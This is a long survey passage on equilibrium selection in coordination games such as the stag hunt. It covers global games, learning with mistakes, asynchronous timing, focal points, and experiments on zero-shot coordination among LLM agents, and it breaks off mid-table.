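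In *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026) find several equilibria when nobody observes anyone's actions. Their version of the currency attack includes a large investor who can pay to defend the peg without the speculators seeing it. Defending is worthwhile only at intermediate fundamentals, where it could change the result. If speculators expect a strong defense, they attack only at very low signals. This widens the range of fundamentals in which defending changes the result, so the investor defends more often. If speculators expect no defense, they attack more readily, the range narrows, and defending is no longer worth its cost. For one set of parameters, Lukyanov and Yosifov prove that there are exactly three equilibria in which all speculators use the same threshold, two with an active defense and one without.

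### Beliefs about rank

The economist Christopher Sims raised a related complaint that there is no basis for arguing about the relative precision of the noisy signals if nobody knows what they correspond to in real life. Morris and Shin responded by looking for a condition that doesn't mention signals. They published the full version in 2016 with the economist Muhamet Yildiz.

A player's rank belief is the probability they assign to another player having a lower estimate of θ than their own. In the original global game, this probability is 1/2 at every signal. Morris, Shin and Yildiz prove that whenever there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs, only one action is rationalizable, meaning that it survives every round of deleting dominated strategies.

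*Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to a large population playing the investment game. Suppose each player in a group thinks the share of the population less optimistic than themselves is within ε of 1/2, and expects at least a share 1 − ε of the population to belong to the group. Then anyone in the group who estimates θ to be above 1/2 + 2ε must invest, and anyone who estimates it to be below 1/2 − 2ε must stay out. For example, if ε is 0.1, a player in the group with an estimate of 1/4 must stay out.

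Let $\hat{x}$ be the estimate of the most optimistic group member who could still rationally stay out. Members who stay out have estimates no higher than $\hat{x}$, and this player believes they make up at most 1/2 + ε of the population. Players outside the group who stay out add at most another ε. Staying out is rational only if $\hat{x}$ is no greater than the share expected to stay out, so $\hat{x}$ is at most 1/2 + 2ε. The argument for low estimates is symmetric.

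Rank beliefs also explain the effect of a public signal. In the stag hunt example with *y* = 1/4 and σ = 0.1, a hunter whose private signal is 0.35 sees a 56% chance that the other hunter's signal is lower when the public signal is vague (τ = 0.2), and a 77% chance when it is precise (τ = 0.05). Optimistic players then expect others to be less optimistic, and pessimistic players expect others to be less pessimistic, which makes several equilibria possible. Morris and Shin point out that rank beliefs always rise with the signal when signals are normally distributed. The equilibrium is unique if rank beliefs are constant or fall as the signal rises.

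*Crises* (Morris and Yildiz 2019) describes a case where rank beliefs are close to 1/2 only some of the time. Each player's return from investing depends on a shock that hits everyone and a smaller personal one, and players see only the total. Because extreme common shocks are much more likely than extreme personal ones, a player who suffers a huge loss concludes that nearly everyone has been hit. The player then has little idea whether their own loss is larger or smaller than other people's, so their rank belief is close to 1/2. Only the risk-dominant action is rationalizable after such a shock, while both actions may be rationalizable after smaller ones.

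This is a good answer to Sims, but it gives up part of the original claim. Players who lack common knowledge of the payoffs must still have something close to common knowledge that none of them can tell where they rank, and they can lose it when prices or public announcements reveal information.

### The Weinstein–Yildiz theorem

Yildiz also raised a more general objection, with Jonathan Weinstein. Their 2007 theorem applies when every action is dominant in some state that the players could conceive of. They prove that if an action is rationalizable given a player's beliefs, some arbitrarily small change in those beliefs makes that action the only rationalizable one. A change is small if it barely affects what the player believes about θ, what they believe about the other player's beliefs about θ, and so on up to some high but finite level.

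In the investment game with θ = 1/4, both actions are rationalizable under common knowledge. The following chain of beliefs selects investing:

- A player of type 0 is certain that θ is 2, and so invests whatever the other does.
- A player of type 1 is certain that θ is 1/4 and that the other player is of type 0. Investing alongside the other pays 1/4, so this player invests too.
- A player of type 2 is certain that θ is 1/4 and that the other is of type 1, and invests for the same reason.

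The player of type 100 in this chain believes that θ is 1/4, believes that the other player believes this, and so on for a hundred levels. Investing is still the only rational choice. A second chain starts with a player who is certain that θ is −1. That player stays out, so the next one expects to lose 3/4 by investing and also stays out, as does everyone after that. Two players of type 100, one from each chain, have the same beliefs at the first hundred levels but must do opposite things.

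A modeler who adds noise to the stag hunt is therefore choosing among many small departures from common knowledge, and the choice determines the prediction. Lukyanov and Yosifov, for example, say explicitly that they do not claim robustness to arbitrary changes in beliefs. An analyst who knows the players' beliefs only up to some finite level can safely predict only what is true of every rationalizable action, which in the stag hunt is nothing at all. (The theorem doesn't imply that the players themselves face several equilibria, since each of the altered beliefs leaves one rational choice.)

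### Equilibria that survive small doubts

One reply is that beliefs like those of type 100 are far-fetched. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris had already studied a narrower class of changes in 1997. Balbus and colleagues note that Kajii and Morris alter the situation before anyone receives information, whereas Weinstein and Yildiz alter the beliefs that a player ends up with. Kajii and Morris assume that the players share a prior and that the textbook payoffs are very likely to be the true ones. They call an equilibrium robust if every game that meets these conditions has an equilibrium in which the players almost always behave as they do in the original one.

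In the stag hunt, hunting hare is robust but hunting stag is not. To see why, imagine a row of possible states. In the first, which has a 1% probability, Ann has an overriding reason to hunt hare. In all the others, the payoffs are as usual. Ben cannot tell the first state from the second, Ann cannot tell the second from the third, Ben cannot tell the third from the fourth, and so on.

A hunter prefers hare if there is more than a 1/4 chance that the other will hunt hare. Suppose there are a hundred states, all equally likely. When Ben is in the first or second state, he thinks there is a 50% chance that Ann has her overriding reason to hunt hare, so he hunts hare. Ann then hunts hare in the second and third states because Ben might. The same reasoning applies to each later state in turn, so a 1% chance of unusual payoffs is enough to rule out hunting stag in all hundred states.

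The same argument doesn't work for hunting stag. Suppose Ann has an overriding reason to hunt stag in the first state. Ben is forced to hunt stag too only if he is more than 3/4 sure that he is in the first state rather than the second, so the second state must be less than a third as likely as the first. For the argument to continue, each later state must also be less than a third as likely as the one before it. Since 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5, the states in which someone is forced to hunt stag have a total probability of less than 1.5 times the first state's 1%, or 1.5%.

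Kajii and Morris showed that the same limit holds however complicated the players' information is. In a two-player game, an equilibrium is robust if, for some *p* below 1/2, each player's action is best whenever they are at least *p* sure that the other will play their part. Only hare meets this condition, because the lowest *p* that works is 1/4 for hare and 3/4 for stag.

This answers Weinstein and Yildiz only in part. Their chain of beliefs leading to investment is unlikely to arise if the players share a prior that gives the textbook payoffs a probability close to 1. But the result doesn't cover players who hold those odd beliefs anyway, or games that have no robust equilibrium.

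### More players and more actions

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner's theorem, described in the last section, guarantees a single outcome when players have more than two actions, but the outcome may depend on the shape of the noise. This can also happen when players have only two actions. Morris and Shin mention an example by Carlsson with three players and two actions, and a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones. In the currency model, the selected equilibrium depends on whether the large trader or the small ones have better information.

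In both examples, the players' situations differ. When every player has the same payoffs and there are two actions, the shape of the noise doesn't affect which equilibrium is selected. Morris and Shin illustrate this with three players. Investing pays θ if both of the others invest, θ − *z* if one does, and θ − 1 if neither does, where *z* is between 0 and 1. The threshold is (1 + *z*)/3, the same one players would choose if they thought that zero, one or two others investing were equally likely. It stays the same when two players have far more precise signals than the third, even though none of the three then holds that belief at the threshold. An equilibrium that is robust in Kajii and Morris's sense is also selected whatever the shape of the noise.

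Veiel's four-action game from the last section shows how the selection of a single outcome can fail. Each list in the table gives one player's payoffs when the column player chooses a, b, c and d, in that order.

| Row's action | Row's payoffs | Column's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| a | 9, 4, 3, −1 | 7, 4, −1, −6 |
| b | 8, 7, 10, 7 | 6, 7, 3, −1 |
| c | 4, 10, 16, 14 | 8, 10, 7, 4 |
| d | 0, 8, 15, 15 | 4, 10, 15, 19 |

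The game has three equilibria in which nobody randomizes: both play a, row plays c while column plays b, and both play d. It also has a cycle, which can start with row playing b and column playing a. Column gains by moving to b (its payoff rises from 6 to 7), then row by moving to d (7 to 8), column by moving to c (10 to 15), row by moving to c (15 to 16), column by returning to a (7 to 8), and row by returning to b (4 to 8), which completes the cycle. According to Veiel, the cycle arises because row would rather choose an action that is too high than one that is too low, while column has the opposite preference.

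If each player sees all the payoffs with a little noise, this cycle prevents the selection of a single outcome, even as the noise shrinks to zero. Veiel proves that only cycles can prevent it in a broad class of games where a higher action by one player gives the other more reason to choose a higher action. A cycle has this effect only if the players will choose actions from it without being too sure that the other will do the same. Specifically, the minimum probabilities of the other doing so that the two players require must add up to no more than 1.

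This work partly supports global games. When a single outcome survives, it no longer depends on the details of the noise, at least if the noise has the symmetry that Veiel assumes. Veiel also cites a 2013 result by Marion Oury that if every global game with a one-dimensional signal selects the same equilibrium, whatever the noise, that equilibrium is also selected when players are unsure about many payoffs at once. But when a model assumes that players are unsure about a single number, its unique prediction may come from that assumption alone.

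### Private signals unrelated to the payoffs

Uncertainty about payoffs may not be necessary for a unique prediction either. Lukyanov and Yosifov describe a 2025 paper by Mitkov in which the players receive private "sunspots", signals that have no bearing on the payoffs. These signals determine a single probability that the players coordinate, even with no uncertainty about fundamentals. Heinemann and Illing had shown that sunspots do not disturb the unique equilibrium of a global game, but in Mitkov's model private sunspots produce the unique prediction themselves. The uncertainty that matters there is about what the other players will do.

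## The case that one outcome can be selected with common knowledge intact

Global games produce a single prediction by adding noise to what players know about the payoffs. Other theories leave the payoffs commonly known and change something else, such as the definition of rationality, the way players learn or the order in which they move. If any of these theories works, a unique prediction is possible even when the payoffs are common knowledge.

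### A selection rule as part of rationality

Harsanyi and Selten (1988) treat the choice between equilibria as part of rationality. Van Damme quotes their view that game theory should establish both what rational players will do and what they can rationally expect of each other. A theory that concludes only that players will "both hunt stag or both hunt hare" establishes neither, so Harsanyi and Selten developed one that selects a single equilibrium in every game.

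Payoff dominance comes first in their theory, so it selects stag in the running example. When payoff dominance does not decide, the theory compares risks using the tracing procedure. In the stag hunt, this procedure would start with Ann not knowing how likely Ben thinks she is to hunt stag. She treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Ben hunts stag only if he is at least 3/4 sure that she will, so she gives him a 1/4 chance of hunting stag, and her best response is hare. Ben reasons the same way about her. Both then gradually replace these starting beliefs with the other's actual best response. Since that response is hare, each becomes surer that the other will hunt hare, and they both end up hunting hare.

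In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) dropped payoff dominance and relied on risk alone, which changes the recommendation in the stag hunt from stag to hare. Neither this theory nor the earlier version requires players to be uncertain about the payoffs.

Critics find this approach circular. Like the standard argument for Nash equilibrium, it assumes that the players already know the correct theory of rationality. Ann and Ben should both hunt stag if they have common knowledge that rational players follow the 1988 theory, and hare if they have common knowledge that rational players follow the 1995 theory. Each theory is self-enforcing once all players expect each other to follow it, so being self-enforcing can't show which theory is right. Harsanyi and Selten therefore have to assume the shared expectation that selects the outcome.

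People don't seem to share that expectation. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports an experiment with a two-by-two coordination game in which one equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Only half of the subjects chose the corresponding action.

### Learning with rare mistakes

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) replaces reasoning with trial and error. A population plays the same game repeatedly. Actions that are currently doing well become more common, and players occasionally make mistakes.

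Suppose 20 hunters each play the stag hunt against all 19 others in every period. In the next period, they all choose whichever action earned more on average, except that each hunter has a small probability ε of doing the opposite by mistake. Hare always earns 3. If there are 16 stag hunters, each meets 15 other stag hunters and earns 4 × 15/19 ≈ 3.16 on average, so the hunters choose stag next. If there are 15, each earns only 4 × 14/19 ≈ 2.95, so they choose hare.

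| Starting point | Mistakes needed in one period to leave | Average wait if ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All hunt stag | 5 | about 730,000 periods |
| All hunt hare | 16 | about 2 × 10²⁸ periods |

The population therefore spends nearly all of its time at hare in the long run, wherever it starts. The imbalance grows as mistakes become rarer, because the chance of leaving stag is roughly proportional to ε⁵ and the chance of leaving hare to ε¹⁶. Hare is the only stochastically stable outcome here, meaning the only one whose long-run share of the time stays above zero as ε shrinks to zero.

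Hare is selected for the same reason that it is risk-dominant. Hunting stag is the better action only when at least about three quarters of the others do it, so it takes far fewer mistakes to move the players from stag to hare than from hare to stag. Peyton Young reached a similar result in the same year with players who respond to a sample of past play.

The hunters in these models don't reason about each other, so it makes no difference whether the payoffs are common knowledge. But counting mistakes assumes that they are equally likely in both equilibria. Suppose hunters make a mistake one time in ten when everyone hunts hare, but only one time in ten thousand when everyone hunts stag, perhaps because more is at stake. Sixteen mistakes when everyone hunts hare are then about 2,000 times as likely as five when everyone hunts stag, so stag prevails.

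A more common objection is that the predicted outcome can take too long to arrive. If the 20 hunters meet once a day and start at stag, they will probably stay there for about 2,000 years. With 100 hunters, it takes 25 simultaneous mistakes to leave stag, and the average wait is roughly 10²⁷ periods. Until then, the outcome depends on how the hunters have played in the past, so a prediction about the long run is not much use.

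Glenn Ellison replied in 1993 that the wait can be short if people interact mainly with their neighbors. Suppose the hunters form a ring and each responds only to what its two neighbors did in the last period. A hunter with one neighbor hunting stag and one hunting hare faces the fifty-fifty test of risk dominance, so one hare-hunting neighbor is enough to make hare the better choice. If two adjacent hunters slip to hare in the same period, each gives the other a reason to stay with hare, and the block grows by one hunter at each end every period, covering a ring of 20 in nine periods. With ε = 1%, two adjacent hunters slip together about once in 500 periods in a ring of 20 and once in 100 periods in a ring of 100, so a larger population now switches to hare faster. Stag cannot spread back in the same way, because the hunters at the ends of a block of stag hunters each have a neighbor hunting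 hare.

Ellison's reply works for populations with this kind of local structure. If everyone meets everyone, the original objection stands.

### Attitudes to risk and learning algorithms

The prediction of hare also assumes that learners care only about average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let them care about risk as well. A learner values an uncertain payoff *R* at

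$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

which is close to the average when β is near 0. A positive β gives extra weight to good results and a negative β to bad ones. In the stag hunt, a learner prefers stag when the share of others hunting stag is above

$$x^* = \frac{e^{3\beta}-1}{e^{4\beta}-1}.$$

| β | Share of stag hunters required |
|---|---|
| −1 (risk-averse) | 97% |
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 75% |
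| 1 (risk-seeking) | 36% |

The long-run outcome in a large population changes from hare to stag when the required share falls below one half, which happens at a β of about 0.61. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that the same switch occurs in every symmetric two-by-two coordination game where one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the safer action. If one equilibrium has both, it is stochastically stable whatever the learners' attitude to risk.

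Attitudes to risk also matter in experiments with reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behavior in response to rewards. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), agents play a stag hunt over several steps. The least risk-averse agents converged to stag, with a combined return of about 60, and the most risk-averse converged to hare, with about 20. But when the experimenters disturbed the partner's behavior, the hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs.

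Simpler learners can also end up choosing hare. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) cites results on agents that reinforce actions according to their rewards and occasionally experiment. It reports that these agents may settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium of a stag hunt because of what each agent loses when the other deviates.

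Other learners reach stag reliably, but in games that make it easier. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), three learning algorithms reached stag in all 30 runs, while the others didn't converge consistently. The payoffs were 5 each for a joint stag hunt, 0 for a lone stag hunter, 3 for a lone hare hunter and 2 each if both hunted hare. With these payoffs, an agent should hunt stag if the other is at least 50% likely to. The stag hunt in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) has the same threshold. Most pairings of simulated players converged to stag in that game, but pairs of AI players did not. At a threshold of 50%, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, so these two studies can't show whether learners prefer risk dominance to payoff dominance. The evidence as a whole doesn't support a general rule that reinforcement learners end up at the risk-dominant outcome.

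### Taking turns

Learners who only react to the past don't consider how their choices will affect others' choices. A player who looks ahead might hunt stag to get the other to follow, but whether this works depends on timing. If both hunters move at the same moment in every round, hunting hare forever is still an equilibrium. A hunter who tries stag gets 0 in that round, and the other hunter, who expects hare again next time, has no reason to switch.

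Lagunoff and Matsui's *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (1996) has the players take turns instead. Each action stays in place until that player's next turn, so the other can see it and respond. The paper's main result covers pure coordination games, in which both players always get the same payoff. The two agents choosing a data format could be playing such a game. Suppose each gets 4 per round if both use the new format, 3 if both use the old one, and 0 if they differ. Suppose also that a payoff one round later is worth only a fraction δ as much.

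Start with both agents on the new format, and let *v* be the lowest average payoff that any equilibrium could give them from there. The agent whose turn it is can keep the new format. It then gets 4 in this round and at least *v* afterwards, because both are still on the new format. So

$$v \ge (1-\delta)\,4 + \delta v,$$

which means that *v* is at least 4. Once the agents reach the new format, they never leave it. In many repeated games a threat of punishment could drive a player away from a good outcome, but here a punishment costs the punisher exactly as much as the victim.

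Now suppose both agents are on the old format. An agent that switches gets 0 for one round. The other agent then switches too, because that gives it 4 forever. Switching first is therefore worth 4δ, which is better than staying on the old format forever if δ is above 3/4. For agents at least this patient, the new format is the only long-run equilibrium outcome, even though the payoffs are common knowledge.

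This argument does not apply to the stag hunt, where a lone stag hunter gets 0 while the other hunter gets 3, so punishments can hurt one player more than the other. Lagunoff and Matsui point out that a theorem by Prajit Dutta then applies. If the hunters are patient enough, almost any feasible pair of average payoffs above 3 each can result from some equilibrium. Lagunoff and Matsui also give a condition under which moderately patient players must reach the best outcome even when their payoffs differ. The condition holds, for example, if the second-best payoff is less than 40% of the way from the worst to the best. In the stag hunt it is 75% of the way, and the condition fails.

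### Revising plans before a deadline

Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014), in *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games*, get a unique outcome in the two-player stag hunt. Each player publicly prepares an action before a fixed deadline and gets chances to change it at random moments, which almost never coincide with the other player's. At the deadline, the players act once, taking whatever actions they have prepared. The paper compares this to the half hour before some stock exchanges open, when traders can post orders publicly and withdraw them until trading starts.

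The proof works backwards from the deadline. If Ben has prepared stag and Ann gets a chance to revise, she should prepare stag too, because both hunting stag is the best possible outcome for her and she might not get another chance. So once both have prepared stag, neither changes. Each player also knows that if they prepare stag, the other will do the same at their next chance to revise. If enough time is left, that chance will almost certainly come, so preparing stag carries almost no risk.

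How much time is enough? Suppose each hunter gets one chance to revise per minute on average, and both have prepared hare. Ann gets a chance with *t* minutes left. Close to the deadline, each hunter simply matches what the other has prepared. If Ann switches to stag, the probability that neither gets another chance is $e^{-2t}$, and she then hunts stag alone and gets 0. Otherwise, Ben is as likely as Ann to get the next chance. If he does, he joins her and she gets 4, and if she does, she returns to hare and gets 3. Switching is worthwhile if

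$$3.5\,(1-e^{-2t}) > 3,$$

that is, if more than about 58 seconds remain. Before that point, both hunters prepare stag whatever the other has prepared. If they start ten minutes before the deadline with hare prepared, they end up hunting stag together with a probability above 99.9%.

The players in Calcagno and colleagues' model know the payoffs, the rules and everything that has happened so far. They are uncertain only about when the next chance to revise will come, and neither has private information about that in advance. The theorem is therefore the clearest counterexample to the claim that a unique prediction requires a lack of common knowledge.

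The result also depends on other conditions. If the players couldn't see each other's preparations, the outcomes would be the same as in the ordinary stag hunt. If they always revised at the same moments, preparing hare every time would again be an equilibrium. With more than two players, one hunter's switch to stag may not be enough to make the others switch, and a hunter waiting for the last person to join may worry that somebody else will drop out first. Calcagno and colleagues prove uniqueness for larger groups only if the players' interests are similar enough. Three hunters who all have to take part do not meet this condition if they have the payoffs of the running example and equal chances to revise.

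Their model also covers games in which the players prefer different equilibria. If the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent each prefer their own format but have otherwise symmetrical payoffs, they settle on the format preferred by the agent that gets fewer chances to revise its choice. This is because both know that the agent with more chances is more likely to have time to switch.

### Scouting before acting

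When players revise at different moments, one can effectively lead and the other follow. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, removes the leader's advantage. Both players prepare an action at the same time, and each then gets a noisy signal of what the other has prepared, as hunters might by looking at each other's equipment from a distance. They act if both are willing to go ahead. Otherwise both start again, and the delay discounts any later payoff by a factor δ.

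Scouting alone does not select an outcome. If both players expect hare, they prepare hare and go ahead whatever they see. Kuhle therefore adds occasional trembles, in which a player prepares stag by accident and is willing to go through with it. The other player can exploit this by preparing stag in every round and vetoing the hunt until the signal shows stag.

For example, suppose Ben prepares hare but trembles to stag 1% of the time, Ann's signal is right 99.9% of the time, and each delay reduces the payoff by 0.01%. With the payoffs of the running example, Ann expects about 3.61 from waiting for a stag signal and 3 from hunting hare. The signal has to be very accurate because real trembles are rare. If it were right only 99% of the time, half of the stag signals would be false, and Ann would expect at most 2 from waiting.

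Kuhle proves that with trembles like these on both sides, every equilibrium ends in a joint stag hunt with a probability that approaches one as signals become accurate and losses from delay become small. Threats can't prevent this because they can't stop the other player from trembling. The two equilibria respond differently to mistakes, so the result doesn't depend on choosing trembles that favor stag. When signals are accurate enough and losses from delay are small enough, trembles towards stag of any fixed size upset the hare equilibrium, while the stag equilibrium survives trembles towards hare of up to 25%.

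The result depends on the veto. If either player can force the hunt to go ahead at no cost, Ann may find herself hunting stag alone, and all the equilibria of the original game return. They disappear again if forcing costs more than a lone hare hunter earns. A small cost may not be enough. The hare equilibrium survives in an example from Kuhle with payoffs close to those of the running example, a 1% tremble and a forcing cost of 0.01. Two software agents would have the veto if a transaction needed confirmation from both, but not if either could submit it alone.

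### Different routes, different equilibria

The theories disagree about which equilibrium the two hunters, or a population of them, will reach.

| Route | Outcome in the stag hunt | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory | Stag | Common knowledge that everyone follows the theory |
| Harsanyi's 1995 theory | Hare | The same, with a different theory |
| Rare mistakes (Mailath and colleagues) | Hare | Short-sighted, risk-neutral players, equally likely mistakes and a very long time |
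| Alternating moves (Lagunoff and Matsui) | Not settled | Patience; uniqueness when payoffs are identical |
| Public preparations (Calcagno and colleagues) | Stag | Two players, visible plans, revisions at different moments and a deadline |
| Scouting (Kuhle) | Stag | Accurate signals, cheap delays, trembles and a veto |

Without mistakes, the learning and scouting models both keep both equilibria, so a defender of global games would be partly right to argue that they only move the noise from the payoffs to the actions. That objection does not apply to Calcagno and colleagues' model, where nobody makes mistakes and both players see every move.

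In the models of learning and timing, whether players reach stag or hare seems to depend on whether a player can influence a particular partner. Calcagno and colleagues contrast their result with a 1995 model by Akihiko Matsui and Kiminori Matsuyama, whose players also look ahead and revise at random moments but belong to a large anonymous population. No player in that population can expect that switching to stag will lead anyone else to switch, so the risk-dominant outcome prevails. An agent that deals with a stream of strangers is closer to this case, while one that negotiates with a single identifiable partner is closer to Calcagno and colleagues' hunters. If two agents meet once and act simultaneously, without seeing each other's preparations, neither learning nor timing can help them, and they need some other reason to expect the same equilibrium.

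## The case that shared conventions and specifications select the outcome

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that two agents who meet once and can't see each other's preparations may still coordinate if they agree on which option is the obvious one. Suppose two people must each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. The game has a hundred equilibria with identical payoffs, yet Aharon and colleagues point out that people often choose 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such equilibria focal points.

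This view reverses the role that common knowledge plays in the global games argument. The players coordinate because they also have common knowledge of which option both will find obvious.

### Focal points and conventions

Lewis built his theory of convention on Schelling's idea. For Lewis, a convention is a regular way of acting in a recurring coordination problem. It is common knowledge in the group that everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. Precedent usually makes one option stand out. If Ann and Ben hunted stag together last week, each has a reason to expect the other to do it again, and stag is the better choice for each of them once they think the probability of that is above 3/4. If they hunted hare last week, the same reasoning leads them to hunt hare again.

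The theory makes no prediction until someone specifies what stands out to the players. Aharon and colleagues formalize this by having each player give every equilibrium a salience score and choose the highest-scoring one. If players have the same scores and there is no tie for the highest, they always choose the same equilibrium. If Ann scores "both hunt stag" highest and Ben scores "both hunt hare" highest, the game has no focal point for them, even if each outcome stands out strongly to one of them.

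Players with different scores can still match if the options are structured so that only one can be told apart from the rest. Suppose two people must choose the same door out of five, four blue and one green, and neither can tell the blue doors apart. Someone who prefers blue should still choose green, because it is the only door that both people can single out.

### Agreeing on a learning rule in advance

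AI developers who work separately face a version of this problem called zero-shot coordination. Their agents must coordinate the first time they meet, without having trained together or agreed on conventions. Developers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent practices with copies of itself. The agent can settle on an arbitrary convention that works with its copies but fails with other developers' agents.

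Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2020. The developers don't know which games their agents will play, but they can agree beforehand on how to train them. Hu and colleagues' rule, other-play, trains each agent to do well with a partner whose labels have been shuffled:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

Here π₁ and π₂ are the strategies for the two roles, and *J* is the players' shared reward. The relabelling φ is drawn at random from all relabellings that leave the game unchanged.

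Suppose two players must pull the same one of ten levers. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play will choose one of the nine. Other-play shuffles the partner's labels for those nine levers, so the two match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The tenth lever pays a different amount, so relabelling can't swap it with any of the others. Pulling it earns 0.9 every time, so other-play chooses it, for the same reason the two people chose the green door.

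Other-play can't help when all ten levers have the same payoff and the players get only one try. In the stag hunt, it has no labels to shuffle, because stag and hare have different payoffs. Other-play applies to players who share a single reward, but if the two hunters pooled their payoffs, it would select stag, which gives the highest total. This is payoff dominance written into a training rule, and the rule avoids the circularity of Harsanyi and Selten's theory only because the developers have agreed to use it.

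### A light bulb with two meanings

LLM agents could in principle work out such a solution from a description of the game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She acts once, then he does, and they share all rewards.

| Player | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Give up, which ends the game | 1 |
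| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice | Turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | Name the animal | 10 if right, −10 if wrong |
| Bob | Give up | 0.5 |

If both players take "light on" to mean cat, or both take it to mean dog, they earn 10 every time. If they use different conventions, they lose 10. Removing the wall lowers their score by 5, but Bob can then see the animal and name it, so they are sure to end with 5.

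If Alice expects Bob to guess, and thinks he shares her convention with probability *q*, signalling earns 20*q* − 10 on average. This is more than the safe 5 only if *q* is above 3/4, the same confidence that the stag hunt requires. If nothing favors either convention, *q* is 1/2 and signalling earns 0 on average. Other-play gives the same answer, because half of the relabellings turn one convention into the other. Two strangers should therefore remove the wall.

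Most of the models did not. Hayler and colleagues told the agents that their partners were independently developed and asked them to maximize their scores together, but pairs of different models still scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention. It then reasoned that an action usually stands for the first option, and turned the light on for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the "natural convention" and guessed dog.

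Other models had no usable convention. When Hayler and colleagues put the same situation to each model 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played correctly by removing the wall as Alice and giving up as Bob when they saw only a signal. Wording also affected play, even when the payoffs stayed the same. GPT models removed the wall more often when the signal was a red or blue light than when it was a light that was on or off.

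A copy of oneself should be an easier partner. If a model has a stable idea of which convention is natural, it can signal to its copy and earn 10. Hayler and colleagues therefore told each model that its partner was an identical instance of itself. Coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 had been removing the wall about 75% of the time, and now did so about 5% of the time. It turned the light on for both animals instead. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which had removed the wall more than 95% of the time, fell to about 50% when they saw a dog. The models acted as though they and their copies shared a convention, but most of them had none to share. (Whether similarity can justify cooperation when a model does behave consistently is a separate question, which comes up again with programs that read each other.)

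Some models are consistent when they write programs. In another part of the study, each model wrote code in advance for both roles, Alice and Bob, and Hayler and colleagues paired Alice from one program with Bob from another.

| Programs paired | Average score in Cat & Dog |
|---|---|
| Both roles from the same program | 9.75 |
| Programs written separately by the same model | 2.41 |
| Programs written by different models | −0.51 |

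The results behind the middle figure vary widely by model. Separate programs written by Gemini 3 Pro scored 10 when paired, those by GPT-5.2 scored 9.5, and those by Claude Opus 4.5 scored −7.5. Each model had only three pairs of programs, but the results suggest that being copies of the same model does little by itself to guarantee coordination.

More reasoning has mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score with itself fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, because it more often imagined a shared convention. Claude Opus 5, a newer and stronger model, never removed the wall at low effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at high effort, far less than the older GPT-5.2.

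### When labels help

Other-play ignores the meaning of labels, even when that meaning can help players coordinate. In one version of a card game called Tiny Hanabi, each player holds card 1 or card 2, and the first player chooses A, B or C. Playing B is safe and earns 8. The players can earn 10 if the first player uses A and C to reveal the card, but they need to agree on which letter means which number. Other-play treats the two codes as equally good, so its players choose B and earn 8. Hayler and colleagues found that programs written by different models averaged 9.5, because most of them matched A with 1 and C with 2.

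This is what Schelling's theory predicts. The letters and the numbers each have one familiar order, so there is one obvious way to match them. The animals and the states of the light bulb can be ordered in several ways. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which made "light on" mean cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which made "light off" mean cat. Alphabetical order would also fail between an agent that reads the game in English and one that reads it in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

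An obvious code can also prevent a better outcome. In the original Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse code, with A for card 2 and C for card 1, earns 10 every time. Some programs used it and others kept to alphabetical order. Programs by different models averaged 6.5, less than the safe 8. In a simpler game, players could match on a lever that paid 1.01 or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Payoff dominance and salience select different equilibria here, and the agents had no shared rule about which criterion comes first.

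### Whether models choose what others find obvious

People may coordinate because they like the same things, or because they think about what the other person will choose. Aharon and colleagues compared LLMs with people in experiments that can separate these explanations. About 50 participants each in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered 14 multiple-choice questions under different instructions. In the "pick" condition, they simply chose an option. In the "coordinate" condition, they earned points only if a partner chose the same one. The table shows the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

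| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
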